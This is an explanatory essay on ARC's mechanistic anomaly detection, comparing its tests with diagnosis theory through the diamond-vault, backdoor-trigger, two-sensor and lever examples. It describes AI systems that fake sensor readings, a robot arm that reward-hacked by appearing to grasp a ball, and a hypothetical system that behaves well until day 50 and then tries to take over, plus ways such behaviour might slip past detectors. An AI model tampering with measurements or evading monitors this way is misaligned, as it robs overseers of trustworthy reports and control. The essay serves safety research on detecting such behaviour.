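Matolcsi raises another problem, which affects even explanations that cover the observation. Suppose an AI guards the diamond in the vault, and we explain why the cameras show a diamond by saying that the AI wants them to and is very competent. This explanation implies the observation, but it is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and one that fakes the pictures. Yet goal-based explanations are hard to avoid in a world full of people and AI systems that pursue goals. For example, most of us expect food in the shops without knowing how it gets there.

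One ARC researcher replied that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would probably be useful even if the larger plan failed. He later agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem of bare facts, because the networks that matter learn from real data. Someone else pointed out that ordinary training already determines which facts a network memorizes and which it derives from others, so a search for explanations might do the same with the right measure. Matolcsi objected that training only has to make the network perform well, while the search must also reveal any scheming, even if it doesn't affect performance.

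The *Mike's-Eye View* suggests treating the data and the network differently. Training may have shaped the weights to fool people, but nobody has shaped the facts of nature that way. Researchers could therefore learn about the inputs from samples and reserve mechanistic analysis for the network. For example, they could measure how often "Obama" follows "Barack", but would still have to work out from the weights how GPT-2 produces that pattern. ARC has spent little time on this, but the author thinks it has become a set of definite technical questions.

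## What does the test on a new input require of the usual explanation?

Nobody yet has a heuristic estimator good enough to detect mechanistic anomalies, and in 2026 a researcher at ARC listed such a detector as an optional part of the plan. But *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* describes how the test would work with a good estimator G, in enough detail to compare the test with the two kinds of diagnosis.

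Let M be a network, D the distribution of its training inputs, and L(x, M(x)) its loss on an input x. The test has three steps:

1. Find a set of arguments Π for which G(𝔼ₓ∼D[L(x, M(x))] | Π) is low. The actual average loss is low too, so Π explains why the network does well in training.
2. Take a new input x* on which the actual loss is low, and estimate that loss from the same arguments: G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π).
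3. Flag x* as a mechanistic anomaly if the estimate is high.

Estimating a number could help even when anyone can measure it by running the network, as an example in Neyman's *Heuristic Arguments* (2023) shows. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. Measuring the reward again would just confirm that it was high. It is more useful to ask whether the features that account for success in training are enough to predict success this time. A second camera would have shown that the arm wasn't grasping the ball, but Neyman expects that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to exploit whatever loopholes remain.

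### Two photographs of airplanes

Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes, including airplanes and frogs. Its loss on a photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the right class. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about one tenth, so its loss is about ln 10, or 2.3. G also estimates 2.3 when it has no arguments, because it then treats the network as untrained. After training, the average loss is 0.1, a probability of about 90% for the right class. Researchers find arguments Π about how the network combines edges into shapes and shapes into objects, and from these G also estimates 0.1.

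The network's loss is 0.1 on each of two new photographs of airplanes. One photograph is sharp. The other is too blurred to show any recognizable shapes, but it has a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and an attacker has trained the network to answer "airplane" when it detects that pattern.

| Input | Actual loss | Estimate without arguments | Estimate from Π | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training average | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 | |
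| sharp photograph | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.12 | passes |
| blurred photograph | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | flagged |

Π includes nothing about checkerboards, and its arguments about shapes don't help with a photograph without any shapes. G therefore uses its default.

A detector that required only consistency could pass both photographs. Π leaves the loss on the blurred one open, so S, the set of values that the explanation allows, contains every possible loss, including 0.1. If the observation is "the loss is below 0.5", S overlaps with that range but doesn't lie inside it. Π is therefore consistent with the network's success but doesn't cover it, and the test on a new input flags the photograph, as a test of covering would.

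This result depends on the estimator's default. An estimator that assumed every network would do as well on new inputs as in training would estimate a loss of 0.1 for the blurred photograph. The photograph would then pass, as would any other input for which Π gave no reason to expect failure, and the same three steps would be a test of consistency. ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior excludes such an estimator.

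Π can also contradict what happens. Suppose the attacker edits a photograph of an airplane to have the shapes of a frog, then adds the checkerboard. From Π, G might expect the network to give "airplane" a probability of only 1 in 400, a loss of about 6. The actual loss of 0.1 conflicts with that expectation, so either kind of detector would raise the alarm. The formal test treats estimates of 6 and 2.3 alike because both are high.

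Researchers don't always use "consistent" in its diagnostic sense. Keenan and colleagues start from a trusted set of examples on which the network behaves normally. They describe normal mechanisms as consistent with this set, which sounds like the weaker relation, but they contrast these with anomalous mechanisms that are *absent* from it. The response to the checkerboard contradicts nothing in a trusted set of ordinary photographs, yet it counts as anomalous because it doesn't occur there.

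### How the test corresponds to a diagnosis

The new input x* is the context, which is given, so Π doesn't have to explain it. If x* is a blurred photograph, for example, Π doesn't have to explain why someone took it. The low loss on x* is the observation that Π must cover. The activations that the network computes on the way to its output are also observations, but the test doesn't require Π to predict them. They only have to be consistent with whatever Π implies about them.

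The counterpart of a component's modes is less obvious. A battery can go flat, but a trained network has the same weights for every input, so only the input can change between training and x*. ARC expects a mechanistic explanation to refer both to the weights and to properties of the input distribution. The statements about the weights are still true on x*, so they act as the system description. Statements about the inputs, such as "the cameras are pointing at the vault", were true in training but may be false on x*, so they act like the assumption that a battery is normal.

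### Why running the network explains too much

If a loss were covered whenever the weights and the input strictly implied it, every low loss would be covered, because the weights and the input imply the output and therefore the loss. G avoids this by using only the reasoning in its arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* gives the example that G should estimate the constant 2 as 2 whatever its arguments, but need not estimate 2 · 2 as 4.

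The problem returns if someone adds an argument that carries out all the network's arithmetic on x*. G would then estimate a loss of exactly 0.1 for the blurred photograph, and every other input with a low loss would pass too. Similarly, assuming that a battery is "flat and producing 0.8 volts" explains a reading of 0.8 volts. The researchers must therefore find Π by explaining the network's behavior on the training distribution, then apply it to x* without adding anything.

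Even an explanation found that way could be trivial if it amounted to "for any input, do the arithmetic". In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Mark Xu of ARC acknowledged that exhaustive computation always provides a heuristic argument, so ARC is looking for compact ones.

Filan gave an example from physics of what a compact explanation can do. A ball starts at rest at the top of a ramp. If the ramp is one meter high and we ignore friction and rolling, conservation of energy implies that the ball reaches the bottom at √(2gh), or about 4.4 meters per second. The shape of the ramp makes no difference, so the explanation also applies to a ramp with a loop in it that nobody has tried. It doesn't apply to a ball that someone places at the bottom and pushes at 4.4 meters per second. A simulation of every particle would give the right speed in both cases, so we couldn't use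 it to tell them apart.

An explanation can also be too narrow. If Π only listed the network's output for every training example, it would account for the low average loss but imply nothing about x*. The detector would then flag every new input.

The paper on estimators describes two other uses for G in which G receives a record of a network's computation on x*. In one of them, safe distillation, researchers trust a slow network but not a fast one, and they want to estimate the slow network's answer without running it. G may use the fast network's computation because it is estimating the slow network's answer. In the test for anomalies, G receives only Π, because a record of M's computation would include the output whose loss G has to estimate.

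Neyman's version allows a little more. The explanation picks out certain features of the activations, such as the product of three activations, and the detector uses the values of these features to predict the reward on x*. Getting those values requires running the network. How much they reveal about the output depends on the features, since one from the last layer might be almost the same as the output.

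Christiano's newer plans may make it harder to keep the explanation narrow. He described them in 2026 in comments on David Matolcsi's 2025 critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC now imagines a family of estimators Gₘ, where *m* is the amount of computation allowed, and a single explanation with about as many parameters as the network. This explanation should help answer typical questions about the network. An explanation that broad might predict success on x* regardless of how the network achieved it. A low estimate would then no longer show that the network succeeded for the usual reason, so the detector would need another way to pick out the parts of the explanation that mattered in training.

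### A premise that stops being true

An example from Filan's interview suggests that the usual explanation must do more than cover the low loss. In the example, an AI system checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and tries to take over from day 50 on. Its developers train it on days up to day 40 and then use it until day 60. Filan doubted that its behavior on day 50 would count as a mechanistic anomaly, because the system has followed the same plan all along.

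Xu replied that any explanation of the good behavior has to mention the check. Someone who reads the program will ask why it never does any harm in training, and the answer is that the day is always before day 50. On day 50 this premise is false, so the usual explanation no longer applies. The developers can discover this without knowing what the system is about to do.

Suppose the system also tampers with its sensors on day 50, so that its loss stays low. If Π contains the premise "it is before day 50" and G applies it to the new input, G will derive that the system is behaving well and estimate a low loss. The estimate is correct and Π covers the observation, but only through a false premise. To notice the mistake, the developers have to compare Π with the result of the check, which is a value computed inside the system.

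Π might instead limit the premise to training inputs. It would then imply nothing about day 50, G would return to its default, and the requirement to cover the low loss would be enough. The paper doesn't specify how G should treat premises of this kind, so it seems safer to require both that Π cover the low loss on x* and that it be consistent with the other values the network computes.

This definition is intermediate in Console and Torasso's range, with only the low loss in OBS⁺. Full abduction would require Π to predict every activation, which an explanation much shorter than the network could hardly do. The two conditions come from combining the formula with Xu's answer, and ARC hasn't stated the test that way.

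An input can be consistent with Π without resembling the training data. Xu's example is a network that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any in its training data. If it adds them with the same algorithm, nothing contradicts the explanation, however unusual the activations are. Neyman gives two reasons why searching for unusual activations isn't enough. A simple search gives equal weight to every direction in which activations can vary, although some affect behavior much more than others. It may also fail if the anomaly isn't a linear function of the activations.

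### Where the comparison with diagnosis fails

G returns a number instead of a set of possible values, so an explanation can cover the low loss only in the sense that the estimate is low enough. An estimate of 0.12 is clearly low enough, unlike 2.3, but the paper gives no threshold for deciding whether 1.2 is. A single estimate also loses information. If Π implied that the loss on some photograph was equally likely to be 0.1 or 4.5, the estimate would be 2.3, the same as if Π implied nothing.

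A further argument can also turn a low estimate into a high one. New information can overturn Boutilier and Becher's predictive explanations in the same way, but it cannot overturn a strict implication.

The test also differs in having no list of faults. The anomaly detector considers only one candidate, "everything is as usual", and if this doesn't account for the low loss, the detector can't propose a specific fault such as a robbery or a tampered camera. Its alarm is therefore about as informative as Reiter's "abnormal". But unlike Reiter's method, the detector also requires the usual explanation to account for the network's success.

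In diagnosis, requiring an explanation could exclude the true cause and leave a false one if the description was incomplete. The anomaly detector has only one candidate, so it can't make that mistake. But if Π omits one of the ordinary ways in which the network succeeds, the detector raises a false alarm when the network succeeds in that way. False alarms can be a burden, but they at least prompt someone to look at the input.

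### The swapped diamond

In the vault example, the network predicts what the cameras will show, and its loss is low when the prediction is right. The prediction is also right during a successful robbery, because the cameras still show a diamond. Suppose the network's activations represent what the robber does, and Π is roughly ARC's explanation, in which the image comes from light reflected by a stable arrangement of atoms.

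| What happens | Does Π account for the diamond on camera? | Does anything contradict Π? |
|---|---|---|
| nobody touches the diamond | yes | no |
| a robber swaps it for a fake | no | yes, the arrangement of atoms has changed |
| a robber tampers with the cameras | no | yes, they no longer pick up light from the diamond |
| a robber leaves a perfect replica | depends on how far back Π goes | yes, if Π includes why the atoms stay in place |

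For the fake diamond and the tampered cameras, Π's premises are false, so it gives no reason to expect a diamond on screen. Xu points out that random pixels would never happen to form a picture of a diamond, so without a usable argument, G should predict by default that the network will get the picture wrong.

The replica is a harder case. If Π requires only that the atoms have the same arrangement in every frame, a perfect replica satisfies it, and the detector does not flag the robbery. If Π also includes the reason the arrangement lasts, the swap contradicts it, as ARC argued. With a longer explanation, the detector can therefore catch more robberies, but there are also more premises that a harmless event could make false.

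The table assumes that the network represents the robbery. If nothing in its computation reflects the robber, it predicts a diamond in the usual way, and the detector has no basis for raising an alarm. Xu says that the relevant mechanisms are relative to how the AI system is thinking about the situation. The test might reveal a robbery that people have missed, but only if the network represents it.

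### Could the usual explanation cover a robbery?

Ramana Kumar objected that, under ARC's proposal, the usual explanation might cover a new input even though the diamond is no longer safe. He distinguished two explanations of the predictions in training. The one people have in mind, φ, is that the vault contains a diamond and the cameras work. The one the detector uses, π, traces how the network's circuits turn its inputs into pictures of a diamond. On a new input, π might still explain the prediction when φ is false.

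Kumar suggested two ways this might happen. The part of π that looks like knowledge that objects persist might refer to circuits that only happened to behave that way in training. Or the network's concept of a diamond might be one people would reject if they understood it.

This differs from the lamp example, where "The bulb is broken" covered the dimness but was false, because the actual cause was low mains voltage. In Kumar's case, π is a true account of the network, which does make its prediction for the usual reason. But it doesn't follow that the diamond is safe.

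Christiano asked for a concrete example that specified what would be happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuits would produce both the ordinary predictions and this one. He couldn't think of a case and tentatively believed there were none. He also rejected φ as a heuristic argument, because such an argument has to trace how the activations are related and why they lead to good predictions, not just assert that the network works. But he admitted nobody could settle the matter without a satisfactory definition of heuristic arguments.

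Suppose the network tracks only whether something sparkling is on the pedestal, and a robber replaces the diamond with glass. If the network represents the glass and the diamond the same way, π covers the prediction, but the network has no information about the theft to extract. If it does represent the swap, there is something for the detector to find, provided that π includes the premise that the object stays the same. A counterexample would need a network that represents the theft and a usual explanation that doesn't depend on that information, which is the case where Kumar's objection is strongest.

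Christiano claims that no such case exists. He thinks that if every short argument that explains the training behavior also applies to the new input, the network doesn't know that anything strange is going on. One reader complained that this merely defines "know" in a convenient way. Christiano answered that people can look for exceptions, in which a network intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument distinguishes them. At present, they would have to judge by intuition both whether the network knows the difference and whether any heuristic argument captures it, so Kumar's objection remains open.

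### A plan that was the same all along

Xu's answer about day 50 works well for a program with an explicit check, but Filan then described a harder case. People learning chess have to think about tempo and position for the first time, yet at a high enough level of abstraction they reason as they always have. An AI system that waits until it can take over and then does so might also, at that level, be doing the same thing throughout. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

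The hypothesis that a system is waiting for a chance to take over doesn't explain its good behavior by itself. The explanation also needs the premise that no chance has come yet, which, like the premise about the date, is true throughout training and false afterward. Describing the system at a higher level doesn't remove the need for this premise.

But Π might describe how the system decides whether it has a chance to take over, and what it does in either case. Π would then need no premise that holds only in training. On the new input, it would imply the takeover, the false sensor readings and therefore the low loss, and nothing would contradict it. A compact explanation would probably leave out a separate piece of code that never ran in training. A general planner is a more difficult case because the same machinery produces both the good behavior and the takeover, so an explanation of one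 may already contain most of an explanation of the other.

Xu suggested that the detector ignore how the system came up with an action and examine only why the action is expected to leave a diamond on camera. The same planning might lead the system to guard the diamond or to fake the picture, but these actions produce the image in different ways. Filan pointed out that someone would first have to separate the part of the network that evaluates actions from the part that proposes them, which might be as hard as identifying mechanisms in general. Xu discussed a way around this but said he didn't find it particularly plausible.

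In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi makes a similar objection. A system that schemes against people betrays them for the same reason it used to behave well, because it always does what best helps it gain power in the long term. It may also have taken small subversive actions in training that nobody noticed, so the betrayal wouldn't be entirely new. A narrow definition of the usual reason might catch the betrayal but also cause many false alarms. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believes there has to be a definition that catches the betrayal without causing many false alarms.

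Christiano had already replied to a version of this objection. Suppose a network decides on every input whether to tell the truth, and in training always decides to. One explanation of its behavior in training describes how it makes this decision. Another replaces the decision with the constant "tell the truth" and also accounts for that behavior. When the network later decides to lie about the diamond, the second explanation doesn't account for its answer, so Christiano would flag the input, even if the first explanation does. An input would then pass only if every explanation that works well enough in training also accounts for the network's behavior on that input, including explanations that leave out part of the network's reasoning.

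## What if there are many usual reasons, or a new and harmless one?

ARC points out that tampering can have some probability under the training distribution even if it happens in none of the training examples. The best explanation of why a network predicts a diamond in the vault will then include tampering alongside the ordinary reasons. When a robber later tampers with the cameras, that explanation covers the picture of the diamond, so a detector that applies the whole explanation will not flag the robbery. Christiano's stricter rule is part of a procedure he proposed in 2022 to deal with this problem.

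### Leaving out rare reasons

Suppose the diamond can appear on camera for several reasons, and reason *k* accounts for a share pₖ of its appearances in training. The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but if they prepared the training examples carefully, they may be confident that the bad ones together account for at most a small share, ε.

A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in an explanation and leaves out the others. ARC calls it plausibly good if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior in training. For a set R of separate reasons, this means that

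Σₖ∈R pₖ ≥ 1 − ε.

When the network predicts a diamond on a new input, the detector considers how much of that prediction each plausibly good sub-explanation explains, and takes the smallest share. If any of them explains none of the prediction, the detector raises the alarm.

This works even if nobody knows which reasons are bad. If the bad reasons have a total share of at most ε, the good ones make up at least 1 − ε, so they form a plausibly good sub-explanation. That sub-explanation contains no tampering, so it can't account for a picture that tampering produced, and the detector catches the robbery.

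In an invented example, the diamond appears on camera for one of four reasons: nobody enters the vault (a share of 0.60), visitors enter but touch nothing (0.30), a cleaner lifts the diamond and puts it back (0.0999), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.0001).

| ε | What a sub-explanation can leave out | Tampering | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | nothing | passes | passes |
| 0.001 | tampering | alarm | passes |
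| 0.2 | tampering, the cleaner or both | alarm | false alarm |

With ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation must keep at least 0.999 of the total. It can leave out tampering, which keeps 0.9999, but not the cleaner, which would keep only 0.9001. With ε = 0.2, it can leave out the cleaner too, so the detector raises a false alarm on about one ordinary input in ten. With ε = 0.00005, which is less than tampering's share, no reason can be left out, so the detector misses the robbery.

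A good ε exists here only because tampering is much rarer than cleaning. If cleaning were rarer than tampering, any ε large enough to catch tampering would also cause a false alarm at every cleaning.

This resembles Boutilier and Becher's requirement that an observation follow from every maximal set of usable rules, but ARC's version also takes into account how much each mechanism contributed in training.

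ARC acknowledges that real explanations don't divide into separate reasons whose shares add up. If the reasons were separate, the detector would only have to compare each share with ε. If mechanisms interact, it has to search through combinations of them, and *n* mechanisms have 2ⁿ combinations. In a comment under ARC's post, Christiano noted that a computer can check the result of the search efficiently, which should make it safer to let AI do the searching.

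### When every reason is rare

ARC describes a case in which this procedure flags everything. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and images of the diamond stay the same for a billion different, equally common reasons. Each reason then has a share of exactly ε. For any ordinary input, some plausibly good sub-explanation lacks the reason responsible, so the detector treats that input like tampering.

ARC considers false alarms on ordinary inputs manageable. One remedy is a smaller ε, such as one in ten billion, though tampering must then be at least that rare. Another is to have the AI propose a range of plans that rely on the various reasons about as often as the training examples do. Presumably the detector would then judge the plans together. Leaving out any one ordinary reason would lose only a billionth of their successes, but leaving out tampering would lose all the successes of plans that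 depended on it.

In the interview with Filan, Xu gave a more optimistic estimate for new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. If a mechanism doesn't appear in a million clean examples, it probably occurs in at most about one input in a million. A detector could therefore flag every mechanism absent from those examples and still raise few false alarms. People would inspect the flagged inputs and add the harmless mechanisms to an approved list.

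However, this only limits how common each missing reason is, so the missing reasons can still be common in total. If there are a billion equally common reasons, a million examples can include at most a thousandth of them, so at least 99.9% of new inputs would depend on a reason not yet on the list.

Filan raised a related worry about an AI journalist that has to report on an unprecedented event, such as a brief mutiny in Russia. Xu hopes the journalist's usual methods will still count as the same mechanism, as addition does when the numbers are unusually large. Whether they count as the same depends on how finely an explanation divides a network's behavior.

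### How finely should an explanation be divided?

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* shows how a division that is too fine would ruin the test. The game of life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that change by fixed rules at every step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later. Scientists see only the sensor readings and want to know when a signal at A followed by one at B comes from a glider.

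If we could divide an explanation however we liked, the detector would flag every new input. Each new input has some property X that almost no training example has, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells. We could split "gliders travel from A to B" into one argument for when X is true and another for when it is false. The second argument would explain nearly all the signals in training but wouldn't apply to the new input, so the detector would raise the alarm even though an ordinary glider caused the signal.

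ARC wants sub-explanations to be more like terms in a sum than like the output of a classifier that can exclude arbitrary cases. One way to do this is to fix a single explanation first and allow only its parts as sub-explanations. If that explanation doesn't mention X, none of its parts will either. ARC also hopes that an argument that never uses X would still count as covering an input on which X has changed.

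Dividing the mechanisms too coarsely causes the opposite error. If an explanation included only the fact that the picture stays the same from one frame to the next, and not the reason, it would cover a real diamond and a fake one equally well, so no sub-explanation could leave out the fake. The division has to be fine enough to separate tampering from the ordinary reasons, but not so fine that every ordinary input has its own mechanism.

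It also matters which behavior the scientists explain. In ARC's example, each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, and a signal at A followed by one at B occurs on 0.01% of steps. If the sensors were independent, this pair would occur on 0.0001% of steps. Coincidence therefore accounts for about 1% of the pairs, which is too much to leave out if a sub-explanation has to explain 99.9% of them. ARC suggests explaining the correlation between the sensors instead. Coincidences don't contribute to the correlation, so a sub-explanation can ignore them, and the detector can distinguish them from gliders.

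### A defense nobody has seen before

The detector can also raise the alarm when the AI system has protected the diamond. In another of ARC's examples, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defense stops a robber, or because a robber tampers with the sensors. If training includes no attempted robberies, a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out the defense as easily as the tampering. The detector then flags a successful defense just as it flags tampering.

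Choosing a smaller ε doesn't help if the defense was at least as rare in training as tampering. More training examples would help if they included successful defenses, but ARC wants a method for defenses that people couldn't have demonstrated or even understood.

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. If it is meant to catch an AI system that suddenly turns against people, the operators can stop the system and inspect anything unusual. But if the system uses the detector to choose its plans, it would have to reject every new way of protecting the diamond. The commenter Vaniver argued that important cases typically involve new solutions. For example, when a drug is the first to cure a particular cancer, there are no earlier cures to compare it with.

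Christiano replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason but can *remain healthy* for a different one. Filan gave Xu an example in which the AI system can keep the diamond only by beating the devil at chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a new mechanism for keeping a diamond, but the camera still shows the diamond because it is there.

This distinction is hard to express with a single sensor. The defense keeps the diamond safe, and the safe diamond then appears on camera. The normal reason for the picture could include any part of that chain of causes, and nothing marks the point where the diamond enters the chain. ARC proposes to find that point with a second sensor.

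### Two sensors

Suppose there is a camera that looks for a diamond and a scale that checks for its weight. In Xu's version, the diamond is present in half of the training examples, so each sensor is on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on 25% of the time. In fact both are on 50% of the time, because the diamond turns on both. The proposal allows each sensor to be on for any reason, but the two have to agree for the same reason as in training:

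1. Explain why both sensors are so often on together in training.
2. Consider every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of this, for example 99.9%.
3. Keep only those that also explain, on the new input, why the camera is on and why the scale is on. They may use any mechanism for this, even one that never occurred in training.
4. Raise the alarm if any of the remaining sub-explanations fails to explain why both sensors are on together.

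A small calculation shows how this could work. Let D be 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it isn't. Let N₁ be 1 if something else turns on the camera, and N₂ be 1 if something else turns on the scale. To keep things simple, assume that this happens only when the diamond is gone. The camera's reading is then D + N₁ and the scale's is D + N₂. Both are on when the product of the readings is 1:

(D + N₁)(D + N₂) = D² + DN₁ + DN₂ + N₁N₂.

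The two middle terms are always zero, because nothing else turns on a sensor while the diamond is present. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on by mistake when the diamond is gone, independently of the other. In training, D² then averages 0.5 and N₁N₂ averages 0.0000005, a millionth as much. A sub-explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the agreement must include D² but can leave out N₁N₂.

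If a robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors, D is 0 while N₁ and N₂ are 1. N₁ explains the camera's reading and N₂ explains the scale's, so a sub-explanation without N₁N₂ satisfies step 3. But only N₁N₂ could explain why both sensors are on together, so the detector raises the alarm.

If the AI system stops the robber instead, D is 1. A sub-explanation without the defense can't explain either reading, so step 3 removes it. The remaining ones include the defense and therefore imply that the diamond is present. Since they also include D², they explain the agreement too, and the input passes.

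### Five levers

Xu uses an example with levers to show why this matters when a system chooses its own actions. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. There are five levers, all off, and each costs $1 to switch on. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. Levers 4 and 5 each turn on one of the two sensors. A system that looks for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will choose levers 4 and 5.

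| Levers switched on | Cost | Sensors | Diamond | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | both off | stolen | not needed |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | both on | stolen | alarm |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | both on | safe | passes |
| all five | $5 | both on | safe | alarm |

A detector without step 3 would raise the alarm for the wall too, since neither walls nor tampering occurred in training. With step 3, the wall has to be part of the explanation because nothing else accounts for the readings. The system can then choose the $3 plan, which protects the diamond.

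The last row follows from applying the four steps literally. With all five levers on, a sub-explanation can attribute the readings to levers 4 and 5 and leave out the wall, and so fail to explain the agreement. Xu says it doesn't really matter whether the system also switches on levers 4 and 5. A false alarm here would do little harm, because the plan that leaves them off passes.

### A choice about what to cover

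The proposal resembles Console and Torasso's choice of which observations a diagnosis has to cover. The usual explanation from training has to imply that the sensors agree, but it only has to be compatible with how the diamond came to be safe.

This choice fits their guidance to require covering only where the list of possible explanations is complete. The training examples may well include every good way for a diamond to affect a camera and a scale, but can't include every good way to protect one.

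Both sensor readings still need an explanation. That explanation can use new mechanisms, but the explanation of why the readings agree cannot. The researchers therefore choose which observations need explaining and which mechanisms can explain each one.

The proposal also conflicts with strict implication. If an explanation strictly implies that the camera is on and that the scale is on, it also implies that both are on. No sub-explanation could then pass step 3 and fail step 4, so the detector would never raise the alarm. Xu acknowledged that the idea sounds absurd, but he hopes that an explanation needn't combine the two readings unless combining them was important in training. ARC doesn't know in general what it means to explain a correlation on a single input. It thinks this makes sense for one simple method that tracks averages and correlations through a computation, but is "just not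 sure if it will work" for the whole proposal.

### Further ways it could fail

The calculation with D also assumes that the explanation has a single term for the diamond being safe, however it came to be safe. Suppose the explanation instead has separate terms for "safe because nobody came" (Q) and "safe because the system stopped a robber" (W). Then D = Q + W, and D² = Q² + 2QW + W². If W was always zero in training, a sub-explanation can leave out W², and the detector flags the defense again. The proposal therefore needs a network whose computation passes through something like "the diamond is safe", and an explanation that represents this with a single term.

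A different problem arises if tampering has a common cause. Filan suggested that if an AI system is very good at getting what it wants, its wish to show a diamond might explain both readings and their agreement. Xu replied that an explanation must detail how the system manipulated each sensor. ARC would also allow a sub-explanation that includes a robber's effect on each sensor but omits the correlation the robber creates between them. Xu admitted he found this area confusing, particularly for systems that choose actions rather than just make predictions.

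Filan also asked about harmless improvements to the sensors. If an AI system keeps the people who watch the cameras healthy and alert, their judgments may agree more often. Xu thought that people might have to make such upgrades themselves, slowly enough to check the results. If they added a sixth camera to the existing five, for example, the detector would ignore it until they collected a new clean set of examples with all six.

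Even when the test works as ARC intends, some of its results may seem strange. ARC gives the example of recognizing a strawberry by its usual combination of color, shape, seeds and flavor. If someone reads a strawberry's genome, synthesizes an identical one and grows a plant from it, the fruit doesn't count as a strawberry, because its genes occur together for a new reason, which is that someone copied them. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should count, but if robots have never picked strawberries before, this again depends on separating the fruit from how it reached the plate.

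In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false alarms among the objections that worried him most. In 2023, Xu thought that most likely none of this would work. But he thought that if ARC managed to detect anomalies at all, it would probably find a way to allow for harmless new situations.

### Can we always tell two mechanisms apart?

All these procedures assume that tampering and the normal mechanism differ in some way that a detector can find with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests this assumption on prime numbers. Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime takes a smaller number *a* and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes pass for every choice of *a*, and most other numbers fail for at least one, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for all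 of them.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the test because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, the numbers just below its three prime factors. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors. In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors that show happy people, a prime to people who really are happy, and a Carmichael number to tampering. If someone asks an AI system for a number that passes and also has a property rare among primes, the system may well return a Carmichael number.

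Mathematicians can tell the two apart with better tests, such as the Miller–Rabin test. It uses the fact that when we divide by a prime, only numbers with remainder 1 or −1 have squares with remainder 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves the remainder 67. But 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, which also leaves the remainder 1, so 561 can't be prime.

ARC knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and nobody has an efficient way to distinguish them. It doesn't consider this strong evidence, partly because it has no exact definition of "different mechanisms". People used Fermat's primality test for a long time before they found better tests in the 1970s, and ARC sees no automatic way to get from Fermat's test to the better ones. Training might likewise produce a network that predicts the sensor readings well without giving anyone a way to recognize tampering.

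Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some exact version of the claim is true and enough to rule out tampering. If it is false, other methods have the same problem, because even someone who understood the network completely would have no efficient way to tell whether a plan works by tampering. ARC's alternatives include making the sensors so hard to manipulate that doing the task honestly is easier.

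### Is the training set clean?

The detector is guaranteed to catch tampering only if ε is at least as large as the total share of bad reasons in training. If tampering had a share of 0.01 in the vault example instead of 0.0001, an ε of 0.001 would be too small. Every plausibly good sub-explanation would have to include tampering, so the detector would not flag the robbery.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) considers it realistic to assume that a trusted set contains no tampering, because labeled examples of tampering would be hard to get. Researchers would need a further measurement, such as human judgment, to identify real examples, and the aim is to find methods that work even when tampering can fool that measurement too. Fake examples might be too hard to build while keeping researchers sure of what really happened. But if tampering can fool human judgment, people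 can't confirm that the trusted set is clean by that judgment alone.

Filan's objection about an AI system that always tries to make the diamond look safe led Xu to the same question. Xu said he didn't quite know how to establish that a supposedly clean set is clean. One idea was to start with an untrained network, whose random actions couldn't hack all the sensors, and check whether more capable versions keep the diamond on camera for the same reason.

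Checking a sample of the training examples by hand gives some assurance. If people inspect 3,000 randomly chosen examples and find no tampering, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all the examples were tampered with. For an ε of one in a billion, they would have to inspect three billion. Both figures assume that the inspectors would recognize tampering if they saw it.

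## What do working detectors test, and how well do they do it?

Working detectors lack a usable heuristic estimator, so they compare a new input with trusted examples. Some flag an input if its activations fall outside the range those examples produced, which is close to a test of consistency. Others flag it unless something trusted gives a reason to expect the network's output, which is closer to a test of covering. This classification is inferred from what the detectors measure, since the papers describing them don't use these terms.

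Most of the evidence comes from backdoors. A backdoor is a response that someone trains into a network to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as the checkerboard on the blurred photograph. Researchers use backdoors because they know exactly which inputs should set off the abnormal mechanism.

### Staying within the usual range

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a cloud of other points. A detector can use it in four steps:

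1. Run the network on the trusted examples and record the activations at one layer.
2. Compute the average of each activation, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary and which of them vary together.
3. For a new input with activations *a*, compute d = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).
4. Flag the input if *d* is above a threshold that few normal inputs exceed.

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that sets both to 2 has a distance of about 2.1. If it sets one to 2 and the other to −2, the distance is about 8.9, because that combination hardly ever occurs.

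A small distance means the activations are in their usual range, much as 1.4 volts is within a normal battery's range. The calculation gives no reason to expect the output.

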